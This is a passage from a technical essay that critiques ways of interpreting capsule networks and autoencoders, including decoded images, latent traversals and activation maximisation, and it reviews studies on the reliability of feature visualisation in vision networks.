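Some variation is justified, because capsules of the same length typically have smaller values in each dimension when they have more dimensions. In a 16-number capsule of length 0.9, the root-mean-square size of a number is 0.9/√16, or about 0.23. In a 32-number DeepCaps capsule of the same length, it is about 0.16. If the capsules in *PointCaps* are squashed to lengths below 1, as in the 2017 network, no input can produce most of the values in the range from −5 to 5.

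In *Towards the characterization of representations learned via capsule-based network architectures*, Saja Tawalbeh and José Oramas measured the range of capsule values instead of choosing it. They ran the dataset through the 2017 network and recorded the smallest and largest values in the class capsules. The overall range was −0.55 to 0.5 on MNIST and −0.6 to 0.6 on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. They took 12 values across this range and replaced the dimension's original value with each one, whereas other researchers had added an amount to the original.

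In two more recent capsule designs, varying a dimension within the usual range of ±0.25 had a barely noticeable effect, while varying it across the measured range rotated the digits 1 and 6 and deformed a 9. A reader who saw only the narrow range might conclude that the dimension encoded nothing.

The overall range can also be too wide for some capsules. On MNIST, both ends of the range come from the capsule for 5, while the capsule for 6 produced values only from −0.1 to 0.47. Setting a dimension of the capsule for 6 to −0.55 therefore goes far below anything a real 6 produced. Tawalbeh and Oramas repeated the analysis with a separate range for each digit to address this. Each of those ranges still covers all 16 dimensions of a capsule together, so a dimension that varies little can be set to values it never had.

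In *TextCaps*, Jayasundara, Rajasegaran and colleagues (2019) perturbed capsules to create extra training images for handwriting datasets with only 200 examples per character. When they did not limit the size of the changes, a decoded H turned into an A, and another letter became unrecognisable. This A, decoded from the capsule for H, is poor evidence that the capsule responds to As, because the decoder was extrapolating.

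To prevent such distortions, they limited the change to half the observed range of that dimension for that character, with a second limit averaged over all characters. Values can still leave the observed range, because the rule adds to positive values and subtracts from negative ones. If a dimension runs from −0.2 to 0.4, half the range is 0.3, and a value at 0.4 can move to 0.7.

### Vectors that no image can produce

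A dimension can stay within its measured range and still give an impossible vector. Suppose that 15 of a capsule's 16 numbers contribute 0.80 to its squared length and the last number is 0.1. The squared length is 0.81 and the length is 0.90, which is normal for a digit that is present. Now set the last number to 0.5, which lies within the measured MNIST range:

$$\|v\| = \sqrt{0.80 + 0.5^2} = \sqrt{1.05} \approx 1.02$$

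Squashing keeps every output shorter than 1, so no image could produce this vector. With the other 15 numbers fixed, the last one must stay below √0.20, or about 0.45. The decoder still returns a picture, which may look normal.

The smaller changes in the 2017 experiment can cause the same problem. Take a capsule of length 0.9 and add 0.25 to a dimension whose value is $c$. The squared length becomes

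$$0.81 + 0.5c + 0.0625$$

which reaches 1 when $c$ is 0.255. That is only slightly above the root-mean-square size of 0.23, so many capsules probably contain a number this large.

Even when the capsule could still produce the changed vector, the vector's length usually changes. For example, raising one number from 0.1 to 0.35 in a capsule of length 0.90 increases the length to 0.96. The decoded image then reflects a change in activation as well as direction. A researcher can separate the two effects by rescaling each changed vector to the original length before decoding, although this slightly changes the other 15 numbers.

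A length below 1 does not guarantee that some image produces the vector, because the encoder may never output those 16 values together. Matrix capsules have no such length limit on the pose matrix, so for them the observed values are the main guide.

### Why one dimension often changes several things

Tawalbeh and Oramas found that changing a single dimension often altered both the rotation and the thickness of a digit. The same dimension could also affect different features in different digits. They concluded that the capsules might be interpretable but their representations are not disentangled, meaning that separate properties do not have separate dimensions. Thickness and shape also changed together in the two-number capsules of Shahroudnejad and colleagues, as one would expect when a capsule has only two numbers to represent all the variation in a digit.

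The training loss gives a reason to expect this. We can rotate the 16-dimensional space of one capsule in the 2017 network by multiplying every matrix that makes predictions for that capsule by the rotation, and applying the opposite rotation to the decoder weights for its 16 numbers. Rotation preserves lengths and scalar products, so routing and classification don't change. The decoded images don't change either, because the two rotations cancel. The loss is therefore identical, but each of the 16 numbers is now a mixture of the old ones. If one dimension had encoded thickness and another slant, rotating those two by 45 degrees would make both dimensions encode both properties.

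The loss is therefore no lower for a network with a separate thickness dimension than for one that mixes thickness with slant. A separate dimension for one property can still arise, as it did for width, perhaps because the usual training algorithm adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so doesn't treat all directions alike. But researchers have no strong reason to examine only the 16 given dimensions. They could equally well examine the directions along which the capsule's vectors vary most across the dataset.

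Each capsule can rotate independently because it has its own matrices and decoder weights. This explains why dimension 7 might control rotation in a 9 and something else in a 4. It also means that similar numbers in two capsules need not describe similar shapes, which weakens an argument by Shahroudnejad and colleagues. They found that the two numbers in the capsule for 1 were similar to those in the capsule for 7, as were those for 3 and 5, and expected the network to confuse these pairs.

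Rajasegaran and colleagues used a class-independent decoder to address the mismatch between digits. In the 2017 design, the position of the non-zero numbers reveals the digit. The DeepCaps decoder receives only the 32 numbers of the selected capsule and applies the same weights to them for every digit. In their trained models, dimension 29 always controlled vertical elongation and dimension 1 always controlled thickness. When they changed dimension 28, all the digits they show stretched vertically. With a 2017-style decoder, the corresponding change shrank a 7, stretched a 1 and rotated a 9.

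Rajasegaran and colleagues write that the new decoder guarantees that each dimension has the same meaning in every class, but this claim is too strong. The decoder is non-linear, so the effect of changing one number still depends on the other 31. Rotating all the capsules together also leaves the loss unchanged, so a shared decoder can align the dimensions across digits without giving each dimension a single property. The researchers also report that several dimensions share an attribute. The dimensions that varied most across the dataset produced clear global changes, such as rotation or elongation, while those that varied least produced local or mixed changes.

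Another advantage of the shared decoder is that it must use the 32 values to determine which digit to draw, so a correct digit is better evidence of what those values encode. The mask still has a selection effect, because training uses only the capsule of the correct class.

### Latent traversals in variational autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, researchers call dimension perturbation a latent traversal. They encode an image, take the mean of each latent dimension, change one of these means and decode the result. The latent vector has no maximum length, but a traversal can still enter regions where the encoder places no input.

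Suppose a dataset has two groups of images, with latent codes near (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so each dimension ranges from about −2 to 2. A traversal that starts at (2, 2) and changes only the first dimension ends at (−2, 2), which is far from both groups even though each value is within its observed range. As the traversal moves away from the first group, the images show what the decoder produces for codes unlike those in the dataset, which may have little to do with either group.

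In *dp VAEs*, Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian (2019) call such regions latent pockets when the model's standard bell curve makes them likely but few or no inputs have codes there. They trained variational autoencoders on points arranged in two crescents and compared four terms that researchers add to the loss to improve the latent code. With three of these terms, codes from the pockets decoded to points outside the crescents. All three encourage the model to use separate dimensions for separate properties, so the models people are most likely to choose for traversals can also have this problem.

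To find pockets, Bhalodia and colleagues drew codes from the bell curve and calculated how densely the training data's codes were packed around each one. The same calculation works for every step of a traversal. They also trained an invertible network that maps the uneven latent space to one that follows the bell curve closely. Codes drawn from this second space decoded to points on the crescents.

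A traversal may also produce a row of identical pictures, possibly because the dimension has collapsed. Bhalodia and colleagues note that a variational autoencoder can easily ignore its latent variables if the decoder is expressive enough to model the images without them. A researcher can check for collapse by measuring how much the dimension's mean varies across the dataset. If the mean varies, the encoder is still responding to the input, but the decoder isn't using the difference. In a capsule, a dimension that the decoder doesn't use still contributes to the vector's length, so it can affect the classification.

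### Decoders for large vision encoders

Decoders for larger codes can have the opposite problem and react too strongly to changes in the code. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, built a decoder for DINOv3, a large vision encoder. The code has 768 numbers for each 16-by-16-pixel patch. They added fine detail from a small second encoder to the DINOv3 features, and the decoder then reproduced photographs very accurately, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.3. On this logarithmic scale, a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error.

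When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the code, the score fell to 17.7, which means the squared error was about 29 times as large. With noise of 0.2, the score fell to 13.7. They attribute this to directions in the code that lead away from the region where real images lie. Training never required the decoder to produce sensible output along those directions, and a larger code has more of them. In a toy experiment, they placed two-dimensional data in a space of up to 128 dimensions and controlled how sensitive the decoder was to the extra directions. The size of the space hardly mattered when the decoder was insensitive to them, but when it was highly sensitive, the decoded data lost their structure in the largest space.

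These noise tests changed all 768 numbers in a patch's code at once. Noise of 0.1 in each number moves the code by about 2.8 in total, much further than changing one number by 0.1. The tests therefore don't show how badly a single-dimension traversal would behave, but a dramatic change in the picture could still come from the decoder being too sensitive to changes in the code.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder on codes with varying amounts of noise, leaving the encoder unchanged. The decoder's score fell slightly on clean codes, to 30.9, but rose from 17.7 to 23.8 on codes with noise of 0.1. How much a picture changes in a traversal therefore depends partly on the decoder, so the size of the change is not a sound basis for ranking units by importance.

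### Finding shortcuts in a dataset

Latent traversal can help find shortcuts, features that predict the label in a dataset but have no real bearing on the task. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a variational autoencoder with 10 or 32 latent dimensions on each of six datasets. They ranked the dimensions by how much their values differed between classes and by how heavily a simple classifier relied on them. A person then looked at traversals of the top dimensions and judged whether each showed a valid feature or a shortcut. In all six datasets, the shortcut was among the top three dimensions.

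In a dataset of lemon photographs labelled by quality, moving dimension 2 from −3.75 to 3.64 changed the zoom, and close-ups tended to be labelled "bad quality". Müller and colleagues say nobody had reported this shortcut before. In a set of chest X-rays, the top dimension changed the patient's position. Patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner, so a classifier could use their position instead of the condition of their lungs. The lungs' appearance also changed along the same traversal, and a person had to recognise that the dimension mixed position with lung appearance.

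The method suits decoded images because it is meant to find what information in the dataset accompanies the label. A decoder can reveal such associations even if no particular classifier uses them. The lemon traversal shows that a classifier could learn to rely on zoom, but we would have to test a specific classifier to show that it does.

Müller and colleagues also recommend checking the meaning suggested by a traversal against the real images with the lowest and highest values of that dimension. It is unclear whether their own traversals add to a dimension's current value or replace it. Their formula adds an amount between the dimension's observed minimum and maximum, but they describe the lemon example as setting the value itself. If an image already has a value of 3, adding 3.64 gives 6.64, well beyond anything in the dataset.

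### What to record

A reader can judge a decoded image or a traversal much better if the researcher records:

- the input, its correct label, the unchanged reconstruction and the lengths of all the class capsules;
- which capsule the decoder received, and whether the true label or the prediction determined the choice;
- how the decoder was trained, including its loss, any added noise or sharpening, and any connections that bypass the unit;
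- whether each change replaced the original value or added to it, with the range, the step size and the values observed for that dimension and class;
- the length of every changed capsule vector, or for a variational autoencoder, how densely the codes of real images cover each step;
- how many images and classes the researcher tried, and in how many of them the dimension had the effect that its name describes.

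## Comparing the decoded image with images that activate the unit

To check whether a decoded image resembles what activates a capsule, researchers need an activating image made without the decoder. Peer and colleagues searched for such images, and one they found was the unrecognisable image that partly activated their sneaker capsule.

The 2018 version of their paper, *Increasing the adversarial robustness of capsule networks through scaled distance agreements*, dealt with routing and resistance to adversarial attacks. The search and the sneaker result come from the December 2019 version, which seems to have remained a preprint.

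### Capsules that should respond only to their own feature

A γ-capsule should be active if and only if its feature is in the current input. People should be able to recognise the feature, and it should still help to identify the class after an attacker has altered the image. Roughly, γ is the minimum predictive value that the feature must keep under attack. Peer and colleagues changed both the routing and the training of the capsule network to produce such capsules.

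The 2017 routing uses scalar products, so a prediction can gain more weight just because it is long. Suppose a capsule makes a prediction of length 5 for a nearly inactive parent (a capsule in the next layer) of length 0.1, and one of length 0.5 for an active parent of length 0.9. If each prediction points in the same direction as its parent's vector, the scalar products are 0.5 and 0.45, so the nearly inactive parent gains more weight.

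Peer and colleagues replaced the scalar product with the distance between the prediction and the parent's vector. In the example, the distance is 4.9 for the inactive parent and 0.4 for the active one, so the active parent receives more weight. They scaled the distances so that a parent half as far away as all the others receives 90% of the weight, and they dropped any parent whose share fell below an equal split. They call this scaled-distance-agreement routing.

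The score used to measure the effect is 0 when capsules share their output equally among all parents and 1 when each capsule has a single parent. On MNIST, the new routing raised the score from 0.001 to 0.843, while accuracy fell from 99.76% to 99.62%.

Peer and colleagues changed the training by using adversarial examples, which are images with each pixel shifted slightly in whichever direction increases the loss. They then attacked the trained network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the new network classified 71.6% of the images correctly, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary capsule network. With changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 59.0% and 0.3%.

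### Searching from random pixels

The search is a form of activation maximisation, which adjusts an input by gradient steps until a unit responds strongly. For each capsule, Peer and colleagues did the following:

1. Create an image with random pixel values.
2. Feed it to the encoder and compute the loss below.
3. Move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this 1,000 times.
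4. Do the same from 60 random starts, then average the five images with the lowest loss.

The loss for an image $x$ is

$$J(x) = (\|v\|-1)^2 + 10^{-5}\sum_p x_p$$

The first term is zero when the capsule's length is 1. The second slightly penalises brightness, so a pixel darkens unless its brightness helps to activate the capsule. Peer and colleagues used no decoder and no rule that favours natural-looking images, because either could hide what the capsule responds to.

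Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel changes by the full 0.01 even when the gradient is tiny. This helps at the start, because the squashing function is almost flat when a capsule is nearly inactive. Over 1,000 steps, a pixel could change by ten times the difference between black and white. The published procedure doesn't include a step that keeps pixels between black and white, but the code presumably does, since otherwise the brightness penalty would push unused pixels far below black.

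The penalty affects strongly active capsules more. A pixel gets brighter only if

$$2\,(1-\|v\|)\,\frac{\partial \|v\|}{\partial x_p} > 10^{-5}$$

The derivative has to exceed about 0.000008 at a capsule length of 0.40 and 0.0005 at 0.99, which is about 60 times as much. Once a capsule is almost fully active, the search therefore darkens every pixel without a large effect. This would make the images for very active capsules sparser, even if the capsules responded to the same features.

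### The sneaker result

In the ordinary capsule network, the search drove all ten class capsules to a length of 0.99 with just a few isolated pixels. In the γ-capsule network, after 5,000 training steps, it produced recognisable clothes for every class except shirt and sneaker. After 15,000 steps, only the sneaker capsule failed to give a recognisable image, although the shirt image looked very similar to the T-shirt image.

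The table lists the capsule lengths that the search reached in the γ-capsule network. The last two columns come from a confusion matrix, a count of how the network classified 10,000 real images after 5,000 training steps.

| Class | Length, 5,000 steps | Length, 15,000 steps | Real images assigned to the class | Share of those that belonged to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1,245 | 65% |
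| Trousers | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1,006 | 90% |
| Pullover | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1,015 | 61% |
| Dress | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1,002 | 79% |
| Coat | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1,678 | 52% |
| Sandal | 0.89 | 0.93 | 853 | 91% |
| Shirt | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0 | – |
| Sneaker | 0.40 | 0.59 | 893 | 85% |
| Bag | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1,120 | 86% |
| Ankle boot | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1,188 | 78% |

Peer and colleagues explain the two exceptions differently. Because the network never assigned an image to the shirt class, they concluded that it had not yet learned any features for shirts. It did classify sneakers correctly, so they concluded that it used the sneaker capsule as a "none of the above" class, active for arbitrary inputs. They suggest that such a class is often easier to learn than real features.

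They then put the search result for the sneaker capsule beside a decoded image, which showed a clear sneaker. In their view, the decoder hid the "none of the above" class.

What we can conclude from the two pictures depends on which image produced the activity given to the decoder. The caption calls the search result "the input image", which suggests that the decoder drew the sneaker from the activity this image produced. If so, the decoder turned an unrecognisable input into a shoe. If it instead received activity from a real sneaker, drawing a sneaker was correct, and the comparison shows only that a very different image can also activate the capsule.

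The "none of the above" reading also conflicts with Peer and colleagues' conclusion that the output capsules meet their definition of a γ-capsule, because a capsule that is active for arbitrary inputs does not meet that definition.

### How the capsule behaved on real clothes

The sneaker capsule was fairly specific on real images. Of the 893 images that the network assigned to it, 760 were sneakers, 116 were sandals, 14 were ankle boots and 3 were bags. The network assigned none of the sample's 6,080 T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts to the sneaker class.

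Shirts are the most telling case because the network had no working class for them, so a "none of the above" class should have collected at least some of the 997 shirts. Instead, the network assigned 369 to coat, 327 to T-shirt, 204 to pullover, and the rest to bag, dress, trousers and sandal. Coat came closest to being a catch-all for real clothes at this stage, since barely half of the images assigned to it were coats, yet its search image was recognisable.

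The matrix probably doesn't describe the standard test set, because its classes contain between 945 and 1,070 images and the standard test set has exactly 1,000 per class. If the images came from the training set, the network may have been somewhat less accurate on new images, but this would hardly explain why it classified no garments as sneakers.

In defence of Peer and colleagues, a confusion matrix records only which capsule was longest. A sneaker capsule with a length of 0.4 on every image would still be shorter than a coat capsule with a length of 0.65, so the matrix would look the same.

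But the training loss makes constant activity on real clothes unlikely. Under the margin loss of Sabour and colleagues, a capsule of length 0.4 for an absent class adds 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.045, to the loss. Leaving the correct capsule at 0.69 instead of 0.9 adds about as much. A sneaker capsule that stayed at 0.4 would incur this penalty on about nine-tenths of the training images, so training should shorten it on real images of other classes. The loss does not penalize responses to images outside the training set, so the capsule could still respond to noise or to pictures of other things.

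### Why the low activations are hard to interpret

Peer and colleagues take the low activations as a sign that the network had low confidence in the features it had learned. But a low activation is odd for a "none of the above" capsule. If arbitrary inputs strongly activated the capsule, many of the 60 random images should have done so before the search began, and 1,000 search steps should have raised the length further. Instead, after 15,000 training steps, the sneaker capsule had the lowest value of all ten.

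The search result alone shows little about how a capsule responds to real images. After 5,000 steps, the search reached 0.40 for both the shirt and sneaker capsules, and both images were unrecognisable. On real images, however, the shirt capsule was never the longest, while the sneaker capsule was the longest 893 times.

The search may have failed to find a good image. If typical photographs of sneakers gave the sneaker capsule a length of 0.8, close to the training target of 0.9, then they activated it much more strongly than the image the search found, and the search's failure to draw a shoe would be weak evidence about the capsule. Gradient searches can get stuck like this, especially when they start from noise.

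Averaging the results could also have spoiled a successful search. For example, a unit that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ from the brightness of two pixels has an activity of 1 for the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0 for their average, (0.5, 0.5). Similarly, if a capsule responds to sneakers in several positions or styles, five starting points might lead to five different shoes that each activate it strongly, but their average would be a blur that activates it much less.

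The reported lengths seem to be responses to the averaged images, because Peer and colleagues describe them as the activations for the images they show, and their procedure returns only the average. If so, the separate runs could have reached lengths far above 0.40 and 0.59. Averaging does not always do this much damage. The results for other classes are recognisable, perhaps because the five best runs for those classes ended in similar images.

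### Recognising a sneaker by what is missing

The network might also recognise sneakers partly by exclusion. A sneaker is a shoe without the shaft of a boot or the open straps of a sandal. A capsule that adds evidence for a shoe and subtracts evidence for a shaft or straps would respond to sneakers even if it had learned little that is specific to them.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units of this kind in *What is Missing?* and define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can result from a negative weight from a detector for the concept combined with a positive input from something else. For example, a unit for Irish setters may respond to features of a setter and to the absence of a spaniel's snout.

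Searching for the image that most strongly activates a unit cannot reveal a concept that suppresses the unit, because the search removes that concept from the image. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this on a small network they built by hand, modelled on motion detection in flies. One output measured rightward movement minus leftward movement. The inputs that activated this output most strongly showed only rightward movement, while the inputs that reduced it most showed that leftward movement suppressed it.

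The errors in the confusion matrix fit this reading, but they are weak evidence for it because almost any classifier would confuse shoes with other shoes. All 229 misclassified sneakers were labelled as boots or sandals, and 130 of the 133 images wrongly labelled as sneakers were boots or sandals. If the capsule also needed positive evidence for a shoe, the search should have produced at least a shoe-like outline, unless the search failed. A capsule that worked by exclusion alone would be close to the one Peer and colleagues describe.

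Hesse and colleagues propose reversing the search to find an image that minimises the unit's pre-activation value, which can be negative. A capsule's length cannot be negative, before or after squashing, so a reverse search from noise might have almost nothing to reduce. It would make more sense to start from a photograph of a sneaker and see what the search adds as the capsule gets shorter. If it adds a shaft around the ankle, the capsule probably uses the absence of a shaft.

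They also recommend using attribution methods on images of other classes. These methods score each pixel by how much it raised or lowered a unit's activity. If pixels along the shaft of a photographed boot had negative scores for the sneaker capsule, that would support the exclusion reading. Hesse and colleagues caution that attributions can be noisy, so a negative score does not guarantee that the unit encodes an absence. A more direct test would be to paste a shaft onto photographs of sneakers and measure the capsule's activity again.

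### Measurements that could settle the question

A few measurements of capsule length would distinguish between most of these explanations. The table lists each explanation's prediction for the network after 15,000 training steps.

| Explanation | Real sneakers | Noise and unrelated images | The five search images before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capsule is a catch-all | Moderate or long | Longer than the other nine capsules | At least moderate |
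| The search got stuck | Near 0.9 | Short | Short or moderate |
| Averaging blurred good images | Near 0.9 | Short | Well above 0.59 |
| The capsule learned only weak features | About 0.4 to 0.6 | Short | About 0.6 |
| The capsule works partly by exclusion | Near 0.9, but shorter with a shaft or straps added | Short if it also needs a shoe shape | Uncertain |

Handwritten digits from MNIST would be convenient unrelated images because they have the same format as Fashion-MNIST images. Researchers should record all ten capsule lengths for every image. If noise gives every capsule a length of 0.4, it does not activate the sneaker capsule in particular. If one capsule is the longest of the ten on most noise images, that result would strongly support Peer and colleagues.

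The search already computes some of the missing numbers. The first step of each run measures the capsule's length on an image of random pixels, so the 60 runs give 60 responses to noise. These would only need to be summarized, along with the lengths for the five separate images. For real sneakers, someone would have to run the trained network once over the dataset. Peer and colleagues have released code for the network, so repeating the experiment should take little effort.

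Nobody seems to have published such a repetition, and Peer and colleagues left open the question of when networks learn "none of the above" classes. One likely reason is the limited interest in capsule networks. Researchers also kept using decoders, and *FICNN* (2023), a framework for comparing interpretable convolutional networks, still describes them as a common way to visualise what capsules represent.

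The evidence that the sneaker capsule is a catch-all comes from one class, one dataset and one side-by-side figure. The capsule's specificity on real clothes and the low activations both count against this explanation. A failed or blurred search seems at least as likely, but we can't tell which is right without knowing the capsule's length on real sneakers.

### The isolated pixels in the ordinary capsule network

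The results for the ordinary capsule network are less ambiguous, because the search reached a length of 0.99 for all ten classes and so clearly did not fail. That length corresponds to a vector almost 10 long before squashing, while the 0.9 required by the margin loss corresponds to a vector 3 long. A few bright pixels therefore activated these capsules more strongly than training requires for any real garment.

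Peer and colleagues contrast these images with the recognisable ones from their own network, but the new routing may not be the cause of the difference. The ordinary network was only 0.3% accurate under the stronger attack, which suggests that it had no adversarial training or that the training did not work. Adversarial training can make features recognisable without capsules. Helland and VanHoudnos argue in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) that this training places the boundary between classes sensibly and makes the classifier's output change smoothly with its input. They give qualitative evidence that the two effects together are enough to produce recognisable features.

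Training two more networks would separate the causes: one with ordinary routing and successful adversarial training, and one with distance-based routing and no adversarial training. The brightness penalty may also have exaggerated the difference between the networks, since it prunes images much more severely at a length of 0.99 than at the γ-capsule network's lower lengths.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), a group that includes the three designers of the 2017 network, took a more favourable view of ordinary capsules. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, they attacked a capsule network trained on photographs of house numbers and found that many of the altered images came to resemble the attack's target digit. They concluded that capsule networks use features closer to those that people use.

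The two findings are compatible because the attacks had different goals. Qin and colleagues required the altered image to fool the classifier and to stay close to the decoder's reconstruction of it. This pushes the input towards images the decoder can produce, such as ordinary digits. Peer and colleagues searched without this requirement and found isolated pixels. The decoder cannot fully explain the resemblance, though, because Qin and colleagues rarely saw it when they attacked convolutional networks under the same requirement.

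### Inputs unlike the training data

Even if the search for the sneaker capsule stopped far short of the best image, one image it found is enough to show that the capsule responds to more than sneakers. That image contained no recognisable sneaker, yet it activated the capsule at 0.40 and later at 0.59, far above the limit of 0.1 for an absent class. The isolated pixels in the ordinary network are stronger evidence of the same problem, since they activated all ten capsules at 0.99.

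The mask and the limits of the training set kept the decoder from learning about these responses. When an input unlike the training images activates a capsule, the decoder produces something like the training images that went with similar activity.

Qin and colleagues fed unusual images to a capsule network, decoded the capsule of the predicted class and measured the distance between the decoded image and the input. They flagged an image if this distance was greater than the distance for 95% of ordinary images. The network misclassified 91.0% of MNIST digits with black and white swapped, and the check flagged every misclassified image. The network misclassified 10.3% of blurred digits, but the check missed about two-fifths of those errors.

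The check takes little effort, so anyone who publishes a decoded image as an explanation could also report its distance from the input. A large distance means that the decoded image does not faithfully show what activated the capsule in that case. A small distance is weaker evidence that the image is faithful, because when Qin and colleagues designed attacks on Fashion-MNIST to fool both the classifier and the check, 75.5% of the altered images succeeded.

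The check also works only on inputs that someone thought to try. It could have flagged the isolated pixels after the search found them, but decoding the capsule's activity on ordinary clothes would not have led anyone to look for them.

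## Choosing comparison images that can be trusted

To show that a decoded image misrepresents what activates a unit, a researcher needs more reliable evidence of what does. Peer and colleagues made their comparison images by gradient search from random pixels, so it was unclear whether the decoded images were wrong or the search had failed. A researcher could instead collect real images that activate the unit strongly, restrict the search to natural-looking images, or edit real images and measure how the unit's activity changes.

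### Real images that activate the unit most

The simplest comparison images are those in a dataset that activate the unit most. To find them, the researcher only has to run the dataset through the encoder and record the unit's activity on every image. The unit responds to each of these images, and no decoder has added anything to them.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, gave three reasons not to rely on such images alone. The researcher needs images similar to the network's training data and may not have them. Even a large dataset may lack the images that would reveal most about the unit. And a photograph contains many things, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters.

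Decoded images have the same problem with grass, and averaging the top photographs doesn't fix it. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the pixels had a correlation of 0.8, the average of all images that produce a given activity in a unit is exactly the decoded image.

The individual images are more useful because they vary. Take the unit $u=x_1$, which ignores the second pixel. Among images with $u=1$, the second pixel averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is darker than mid-grey in about one image in eleven. Someone who looks at enough of these images can work out that the second pixel doesn't affect the unit. Among images with $u=3$, the second pixel averages 2.4 with the same standard deviation and is darker than mid-grey in only about 3 images in 100,000. Because the strongest images so rarely include exceptions, it makes sense to add images that activate the unit moderately.

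To check a sneaker capsule, a researcher should rank images from every class, and preferably some unrelated images too. Ranking only sneakers would repeat the selection that the mask makes when the decoder trains.

### How well people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learn more about a unit from photographs or from images produced by activation maximisation. They used units of Inception-V1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with activation-maximisation images, compared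 with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

That experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same ordering and showed no significant difference between experts and lay people. The task was easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activity. It may also have favoured photographs as references, since participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant for natural inputs. That is reasonable, but the result then doesn't extend to inputs unlike photographs.

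In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this kind of task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Participants could rule out an answer by working out what the unit does not respond to.

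The flaw affects comparisons between networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested nine models and found that larger models and datasets did not make units easier to interpret. Its participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. But ViT-B/32's score is about 26 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50's is about 23 points above its own, which reverses their order.

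Participants' ability to rule out answers probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over searched images. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so participants had much less information for ruling out answers. They still did better with photographs (73%) than with searched images (64%).

Photographs lose this advantage when people have to identify what causes a unit's activity. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different part, and asked which activated the unit more. Supporters of activation maximisation expect its images to help with this task, because the method is meant to separate the causes of a unit's activity from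 things that merely accompany those causes. Participants scored 67% with searched images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other references, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible scored 63%. So neither searched images nor photographs helped people much in identifying which part of a photograph activates a unit.

Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Colin and colleagues then showed participants nine photographs, heatmaps and a searched image together, and asked them to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity using a few entries from a large dictionary. Among the six vision transformers in the study, DINOv2 had the features that participants described most confidently but located least accurately. Participants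 scored 71 on its features, where chance is 50, compared with 86 for a transformer of similar size trained on labelled images.

### Altering a network to fool the search

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether an image found by search can completely misrepresent a unit. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, and they altered two networks to show that this is possible. They attacked the popular version of activation maximisation, which slightly shifts, scales and rotates the image during the search to suppress noise.

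Their first method is a "fooling circuit", which they added to Inception-V1. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of a search. Three new units combine these signals, with $k$ a large constant:

$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

Suppose $k=100$. For a photograph of a feather with $F=8$ and $D=1$, the classifier outputs 1, so $B=0$, $C=8$ and $A=8$. For an image found by search with $D=20$ and $F=1$, the classifier outputs 0, so $B=20$, $C=0$ and $A=20$. In photographs, unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers but not to doughnuts, yet searching for an image that activates it produces a doughnut.

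Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each one displayed the visualisation of a different class. The small classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and its errors lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit display any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

Their second method needs no classifier. It works because searched images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In one layer of ResNet-50, they added a second component to each unit's output, with a threshold so high that no photograph reached it. The component stays at zero on photographs, so they call it a silent unit. A search pushes the activity past the threshold, and from then on the added component determines the image. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same picture,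 and the network's accuracy did not change.

Adversarial training offered little protection. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, some photographs activated units more strongly than images found by search did, so the researchers had to lower the threshold. Accuracy then fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%, and the visualisations still became nearly identical.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would also let someone change which photographs activate a unit most. They cite work that changed the top photographs without changing the searched images.

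### Searched images in unaltered networks

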